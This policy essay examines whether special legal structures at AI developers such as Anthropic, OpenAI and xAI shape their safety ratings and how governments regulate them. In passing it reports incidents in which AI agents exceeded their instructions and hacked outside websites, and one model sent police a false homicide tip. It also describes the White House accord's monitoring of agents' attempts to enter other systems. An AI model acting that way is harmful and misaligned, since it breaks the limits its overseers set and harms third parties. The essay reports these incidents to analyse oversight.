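SaferAI, another nonprofit, uses a more transparent method. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Definite commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

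Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total score and includes who makes decisions, who audits them and how the board oversees them. Legal form has no heading of its own, although a trust or a safety committee might earn some credit under board oversight. The main weakness is that Stelling and colleagues took the documents at face value, so a company could score well and then ignore its own policy.

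The table's grades come from the Future of Life Institute and its percentages from Stelling and colleagues. The fifth column averages the letter grades for the five areas other than governance, to remove the credit for legal structure.

| Company | Legal form in June 2026 | Governance grade | Overall grade | Average of the other five areas | Safety policy | Risk governance in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
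| Anthropic | PBC with an independent trust | B | C+ | 2.5 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | C | C | 2.1 | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | C− | C | 2.0 | 20% | 11% |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | D+ | D+ | 1.0 | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX; a benefit corporation until May 2024 | F | F | 0.5 | 16% | 16% |

Without the governance area, Anthropic still leads, so credit for its structure does not explain its whole advantage. But OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears. Google DeepMind and Meta, neither of which has a special structure, are a full point apart, about twice the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The differences between Google DeepMind and Meta therefore affect the grades more than a trust or a nonprofit parent could have.

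SaferAI's results are more favorable to special structures, because Anthropic and OpenAI score well ahead of the other three companies. However, SaferAI scored the policy Anthropic had in May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause work on dangerous models, and the new version might score lower. The two ratings are also not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for one of the six areas.

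Legal form seems to matter even less for openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their models, from training data to government contracts. IBM, an ordinary corporation, scored 95. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14.

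Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to each company's own choices. They also found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose more, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions. IBM also had less to hide, since it said its model cost about $10 million, far less than leading developers spend, and its training methods are therefore probably less valuable to competitors.

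### Separating structure from culture

The main problem with these comparisons is that Anthropic and OpenAI, which took the top two places in the institute's index of nine companies, are not independent tests of special structures. Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI and took their ideas about AI risk with them, so a shared culture could explain both companies' results. Luck is a smaller concern, because a random ordering would put these two companies on top only once in 36 times.

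Founders who worry about safety are more likely to choose an unusual legal structure. Suppose careful founders delay a risky model 60% of the time and other founders 20% of the time, whatever their company's structure. If three-quarters of the companies with unusual structures have careful founders, those companies delay 50% of the time. If only a quarter of ordinary companies have careful founders, they delay 30% of the time. An outsider would see a difference of 20 percentage points even though the structures had no effect on delays.

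The structure would still be evidence of the founders' character, but that evidence stops being useful when the founders leave or change their minds. That is when the public would most need a structure that constrains the company.

Changes within a company are more informative because much else stays the same. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F, though neither company gained or lost a special structure. xAI may have fallen partly because it did not answer the questionnaire. Even so, grades can move by as much as the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind for reasons unrelated to legal form.

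Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The same four had also reversed earlier bans on military use. There is little sign that OpenAI and Anthropic retreated more slowly than Google and Meta under the same pressure, as they should have if a nonprofit board or a trust held a company to costly promises.

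The structures may still be useful, for two reasons. First, a board that cares only about the mission might sincerely decide that pausing does no good while competitors continue. Second, Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons even though it lost a Pentagon contract over them. Its structure may have made that easier, but its founders might have done the same without it.

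### How xAI dropped its public-benefit status

Musk's xAI shows that a public-benefit label may mean little. It incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary business and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, a month later. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Some months later, The Decoder reported the status, compared it to the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic, and said Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report.

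In May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation without announcing it. Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. A year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI alongside Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, and Musk's lawyer still called it one in a court filing. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts that the public found out in August 2025, when CNBC reported on state records showing the change.

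For 15 months, anyone who trusted xAI because of its legal status was relying on a status it no longer had. That status may have had little effect while it lasted. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news, xAI never published any of the promised reports on its social impact. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because xAI held the status for only 13 months and few reports could have been due.

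Critics accused xAI of having used public-benefit status to improve its image, and the company did not answer reporters' questions. The news does not seem to have hurt xAI much. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. There are no prominent reports that investors who had wanted a public-benefit company objected.

The loss of xAI's public-benefit status may not explain its failing grade, because the same founder ran the company before and after. He dropped the commitment quietly, so he probably did not feel very constrained by it. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to drop a commitment quietly, since OpenAI has to notify California's attorney general of major changes and Anthropic now has to keep public shareholders informed.

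### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They thought a single corporation should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google had ended the talks without agreeing to the structure, and DeepMind had told its staff in April.

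Most outsiders therefore learned how far the negotiations had gone only after the talks had failed. The news caused little public protest, perhaps because DeepMind had never publicly promised to become independent. Regulators also had no charter or charitable purpose to enforce.

People had reacted more angrily in November 2018, when DeepMind said the team behind its hospital app would move to Google. DeepMind had given assurances that patients' data would not be connected to Google's accounts or services, and the move also ended the work of an independent review panel. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied DeepMind's hospital deals, called the move "trust demolition". DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. The assurance about patient data was specific and public, which may be why breaking with it caused more distrust than the failure of a governance plan few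 people knew about.

DeepMind suggests what founders with similar concerns achieve without a special structure. Its grades are about as good as OpenAI's in the five areas outside governance. Its weakness is in checks on its managers. Stelling and colleagues gave its policy 11% for risk governance, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a release independently of its executives. The reviewers also saw a gap between the public warnings of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's behaviour towards lawmakers.

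This pattern would make sense if a company's culture determined how much safety research and testing it does, while its structure determined whether anyone could stop its leaders. But this is only one company, and Google's size and other businesses could explain the same facts. Reviewers made similar complaints about OpenAI, despite its nonprofit parent. They wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the staff group that advises on safety, and they criticised the company's opposition to AI safety laws.

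Better evidence would come from decisions in which trustees or a nonprofit board overruled managers. The closest known examples are the two delays to model releases that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested. OpenAI has not said whether its managers would have delayed the models without the committee.

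## How trust and distrust have shaped oversight

Lawmakers who trust a company's structure might see less need for regulation, and officials who feel misled when a company loosens its structure might regulate more strictly. Both effects are plausible, but much of what governments have done has simpler explanations, including Congress's usual slowness and the safety incidents of 2026.

### What Altman told the Senate

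Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit still managed the business and investors' returns were still capped. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he called OpenAI an unusual company, set up that way because AI is an unusual technology. He said a nonprofit governed it and its charter committed it to making AI as safe as possible. In his written testimony, quoted in Not For Private Gain, he said the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

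Altman said that government intervention would be critical, and he did not offer the structure as a substitute for it. He suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold, Altman proposed including models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted to exempt smaller companies and independent researchers.

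Senator Cory Booker asked Sam Altman to explain "why nonprofit" and mentioned that OpenAI had capped its investors' returns. The question was friendly, and Booker had just called Altman "a bit of a unicorn". But he cut the answer short, asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertising, and then said it was terrifying how few companies now affected so many lives, citing OpenAI as one example because of its backing from Microsoft. Earlier he had compared AI with cars, which several federal agencies regulate, and said it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing.

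The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, wanted the law to make AI companies test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He did not suggest treating nonprofits differently.

Despite the senators' words, Congress passed no general law on AI safety. Even on the day of the hearing, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign of sweeping new rules. Altman's reassurance may have helped to reduce the pressure for a law, but the Senate's slowness, which Senator Dick Durbin described at the hearing, is a better explanation. He said the Senate was designed to slow things down. His committee had only just approved bills on the abuse of children on social media, an issue that he said had waited almost two decades for attention. Congress also passed no such law for Google or Meta, which had no special structure to offer as reassurance.

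Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, three days after OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control but that the profit cap would go. He said that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be" (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). This time he urged a hands-off approach to regulation, as did executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He did not mention AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023 (Fortune, 2025).

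Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked Altman what had gone into the decision on OpenAI's structure and its timing, according to her office. Altman told the senators that a public benefit corporation could raise the capital OpenAI needed while keeping to the same mission.

He therefore described OpenAI as a special kind of company both when he asked for regulation and when he argued against it. The other three executives, whose companies had no nonprofit parent, took the same position in 2025, so OpenAI's structure probably had little effect on his position.

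Testimony also gives Congress little power to stop a company from later changing its structure. By the end of October 2025, OpenAI had given up the profit cap and the nonprofit's right to govern artificial general intelligence, both of which Altman had cited when he testified in 2023. Those arrangements existed at the time, but senators had no legal means of keeping them in place.

### Charity law as a source of power

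The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose on the public's behalf, and Not For Private Gain called them its "primary regulators" for that reason. In December 2024, a California deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI citing clauses in its articles of incorporation that irrevocably dedicated its assets to that purpose, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The two offices later used this power to obtain the conditions in the MOU and in Delaware's statement of no objection. They could not have demanded the same conditions of Meta, or even of Anthropic.

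This power comes from OpenAI's legal commitment and doesn't depend on whether officials trust the company. It also gives founders a reason not to start an AI developer as a charity, because they would take on a supervisor that founders of ordinary companies avoid.

California's legislature briefly considered going further with AB 501, a bill put forward on 24 March 2025 by Diane Papan, a Democratic member of the state Assembly. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) reports that the bill applied to "startup venture capital nonprofits" with combined revenue of at least $100 million in any five-year period, and did not name OpenAI. The bill would have barred these nonprofits from selling assets with a total market value above $100 million, and from becoming a public benefit corporation or an ordinary business.

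An attorney general has to judge whether a deal is fair and serves the charity's purpose, and can negotiate over its terms. AB 501 would have replaced that judgement with a ban, so OpenAI could not have offered a larger stake or a safety committee in exchange for permission. The ban would have given the public more certainty, but it would have blocked even a conversion that left the charity better off. Because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, the company might also have challenged California's right to impose the ban.

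Legislators never debated these points in public. On 3 April, ten days after introducing the bill, Papan replaced its entire text with provisions on aircraft liens. She did not announce the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). Her district director told KQED that the policy was complex and that her office needed more time and resources to examine it.

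Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had testified beside Altman in 2023, suspected lobbying. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, he also repeated a rumour, apparently unconfirmed, that Altman had telephoned Papan. Lobbying is plausible, since OpenAI had recently hired lobbyists in Sacramento to oppose AI bills. Papan's explanation is also plausible, because a hastily written rule on nonprofit conversions could easily affect organisations it wasn't meant to cover. The attorney general was already investigating, which gave legislators another reason to leave the matter to him.

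AB 501 survived only as a measure on liens and other civil proceedings. The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0 in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB501*. Opponents of OpenAI's conversion also proposed a ballot initiative that would have let a state board review and reverse it, but no such measure appears to have reached California's voters.

Distrust of OpenAI's restructuring led to a legislative proposal, AB 501, but no law. More than 50 organisations petitioned the attorney general six days after Papan rewrote the bill, and OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control within another month. The critics had more success with the attorney general, who already had the power to act, than with the legislature, which would have had to create a new power.

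### State laws that ignore legal form

The three main state laws on advanced AI regulate developers according to what they build and how large they are. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

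SB 53 has no exemption for nonprofits or PBCs. Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, a developer cannot avoid the revenue threshold by placing its research in a charity and its sales in a company the charity controls. OpenAI in 2018, when it was still an ordinary nonprofit, would have escaped the heaviest duties only because it had so little revenue. A for-profit start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would escape them for the same reason.

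The law requires a large developer's published plan to explain the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows the plan. OpenAI could describe its Safety and Security Committee, and Google could describe a committee of managers. Either description might satisfy the law, which does not require that anyone independent of the company be able to halt a release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities only for academic research, so nonprofit status alone did not exempt a developer.

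Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Published summaries describe it as similar to the other two laws and mention no exemption based on legal form. A company with trustees or a nonprofit parent would therefore need the same outside audits as Meta.

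These laws are strong evidence against the idea that trusted structures weaken regulation. If legislators had thought that a charity's control or a public-benefit charter made a developer safer, they could have allowed lighter reporting or less frequent audits, but they did not. Other regulators do give credit for good internal controls, so such an allowance would not have been strange.

In 2024, while OpenAI still had its nonprofit control and profit cap, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models than the later SB 53, and then convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models, and did not base his objection on any developer's corporate structure. The state Senate later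 passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the investigation to recent cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. Two weeks later the FTC formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

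The FTC treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike, subpoenaing both, although OpenAI had recently loosened its structure and Anthropic was about to sell shares with its own structure as one of the selling points. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites and Hugging Face, and that one of Anthropic's models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

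Legal form has some effect on oversight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act covers corporations that carry on business for their own or their members' profit, which leaves most genuine charities outside the FTC's consumer-protection powers. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are for-profit companies, so the law covers both. If OpenAI had remained a pure nonprofit, it could have disputed the FTC's authority, and the public would have had to rely more on the states' supervision of charities.

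The FTC also asked for some of the companies' marketing materials, according to Engadget. A company could in principle face a claim of deceiving consumers if it advertised protections that its structure did not provide. There is no sign that the FTC is pursuing such a claim. The case would be hard to win because the agency would have to show that the advertising mattered to customers, and few of them seem to know how these companies are governed.

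The FTC had examined both companies before the incidents. In January 2024 it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company to answer questions about their investments and partnerships. The FTC described this as a study that would cover competition, including access to the resources needed for AI. OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's public-benefit charter did not exempt them from the study either.

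### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord is one page of voluntary commitments, and Trump called the approach "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

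Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains how the commitments are meant to work. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and has any faults corrected. An outside auditor or evaluator then tests the same controls. Both the team and the auditor report to an independent board committee, which must ensure the company fixes the problems they find.

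Suppose an auditor discovers that a company's monitoring misses one in five attempts by its agents to reach the open internet. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which tells managers to fix it. If the managers do not, or if the committee decides that a delay would cost too much, the accord sets no penalty and gives no official the power to intervene. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe how they test, so companies can also choose how strict their audits are.

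The board committee resembles OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee. Google, Meta and Nvidia have now promised one too, so the accord extends part of the special structures to ordinary corporations. But the resemblance is limited, because shareholders elect the directors on an ordinary corporation's committee, and those directors need not put a public mission first when safety conflicts with profit.

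By early December the government had added some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, although the commitments are still voluntary.

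The administration treated Meta and Nvidia as lightly as Anthropic, so trust in special structures cannot explain its choice. It was also stricter with Anthropic at least once. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked the company in the spring of 2026 not to widen access to Mythos, its model with unusual hacking skills. Transformer notes that the government had no specific authority to block the model and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. Although Anthropic has an independent trust, it faced one of the government's most direct interventions, apparently because of what its model could do.

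### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive has argued that voluntary restraint is not enough. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI companies had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development.

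VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". This is a notable concession because Amodei heads the company with the best-rated governance. It makes sense, since Anthropic's trust can restrain only Anthropic. If its directors delayed a dangerous model by four months and a competitor released a similar one after two, most of the benefit of the delay would be lost.

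David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, rejects this reasoning. In his reply to Amodei's first essay, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that their liability for harmful products already gave them good reason to do so. He also said that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent.

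Sacks has called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He says large companies can absorb the fixed costs but businesses making many small, specialised models cannot. A $10 million audit would take 20% of revenue at a company with $50 million in sales, but only 0.05% at one with $20 billion. The objection is much weaker if the rules start at $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's heaviest duties do, because the audit would then take at most 2% of a covered company's revenue. A threshold also has a drawback, because small models that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous.

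Amodei has answered part of the criticism. Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, but Amodei wrote in November that obeying a new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has also voluntarily pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. That shows some restraint, but six weeks is short, and no public account credits the trustees with the delay.

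Other critics accept that the danger is real but dispute that Amodei should decide how to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

The blogger thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts they would be strict enough. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little, and Anthropic already keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He also says the evaluators working inside AI companies have not received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If so, an outside check that depends on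 a company's cooperation can weaken even when the company sincerely wants it.

### Do trusted structures weaken regulation?

No law or official decision described here gave a company lighter treatment because of its structure, but structure may still have had an effect. Booker's friendly question suggests that at least one senator found OpenAI's nonprofit status appealing, and senators may have treated Altman more warmly because of it. A good impression could also help a company's lobbyists get meetings, or make officials slower to suspect the company.

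To detect this kind of influence, researchers would need evidence that is mostly private, such as lobbyists' briefing papers, early drafts of bills with exemptions for nonprofits, or interviews with legislators' staff. They could also compare how the same officials treated companies with and without special structures after similar incidents. The FTC's demands come closest to such a comparison, but they went to two companies, both with special structures, and the agency has not explained how it will deal with the others it is investigating.

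### Do broken promises strengthen it?

The best support for this claim comes from the actions of the attorneys general. Delaware opened its review of OpenAI in October 2024, long before the incidents of 2026, in response to news that the company planned to restructure. There would have been no MOU without a plan to weaken nonprofit control.

When xAI quietly dropped its public-benefit status, no regulator is known to have reacted. Unlike OpenAI, which had the attorneys general, xAI had no official responsible for its public purpose. A broken promise therefore seems to lead to more oversight only when someone with the legal power to respond notices it.

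The timing of later actions also suggests that broken promises did not prompt them. No government appears to have responded to OpenAI's restructuring with a new rule in the months before the Hugging Face break-in. The RAISE Act became law during that time, but New York's legislature had passed it before the restructuring, and it covers every large developer. The inquiries into Altman's investments did not begin until Musk's trial.

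The table compares the main actions by what seems to have prompted them and whether officials needed a particular legal form to act.

| Action | Companies | Apparent trigger | Did the power depend on legal form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by two attorneys general, 2024–25 | OpenAI | Plan to end nonprofit control | Yes |
| SB 53, 2025 | All frontier developers | Fear of catastrophic harm | No |
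| Request to limit Mythos, spring 2026 | Anthropic | The model's hacking skills | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Safety incidents and calls for regulation | No |
| FTC demands, October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents | Only in that most charities are exempt |
| California's lawsuit, November 2026 | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in | No |

Safety incidents and new capabilities explain most of the oversight actions in 2026. Even before the summer's break-ins, officials were reacting to Mythos. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who saw a White House plan to oversee tests of powerful models as an admission that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves. But Aguirre campaigns for regulation, and the plan could also reflect a simpler concern about hackers. In June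 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to review advanced models before release, and Crowell & Moring also link that scheme to cybersecurity.

OpenAI has faced more lawsuits from states than Anthropic has. Officials could be punishing it for loosening its structure, but the difference could also be due to its far better-known chatbot or to its having had arguably the most serious incident. Distrust may still have affected how officials interpreted that incident. An attorney general who had accepted a company's assurances a year earlier might be less patient when the company withheld documents, though California's complaint does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the MOU.

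Politics is another explanation. Most voters already preferred government rules to company standards, and AI became a prominent issue in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Voters may have been thinking more about jobs or electricity bills than about any company's governance.

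Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and have promised to investigate AI companies. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general will be able to use consumer-protection law against any developer that harms people in their states, but they will have a much weaker claim than California and Delaware to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose.
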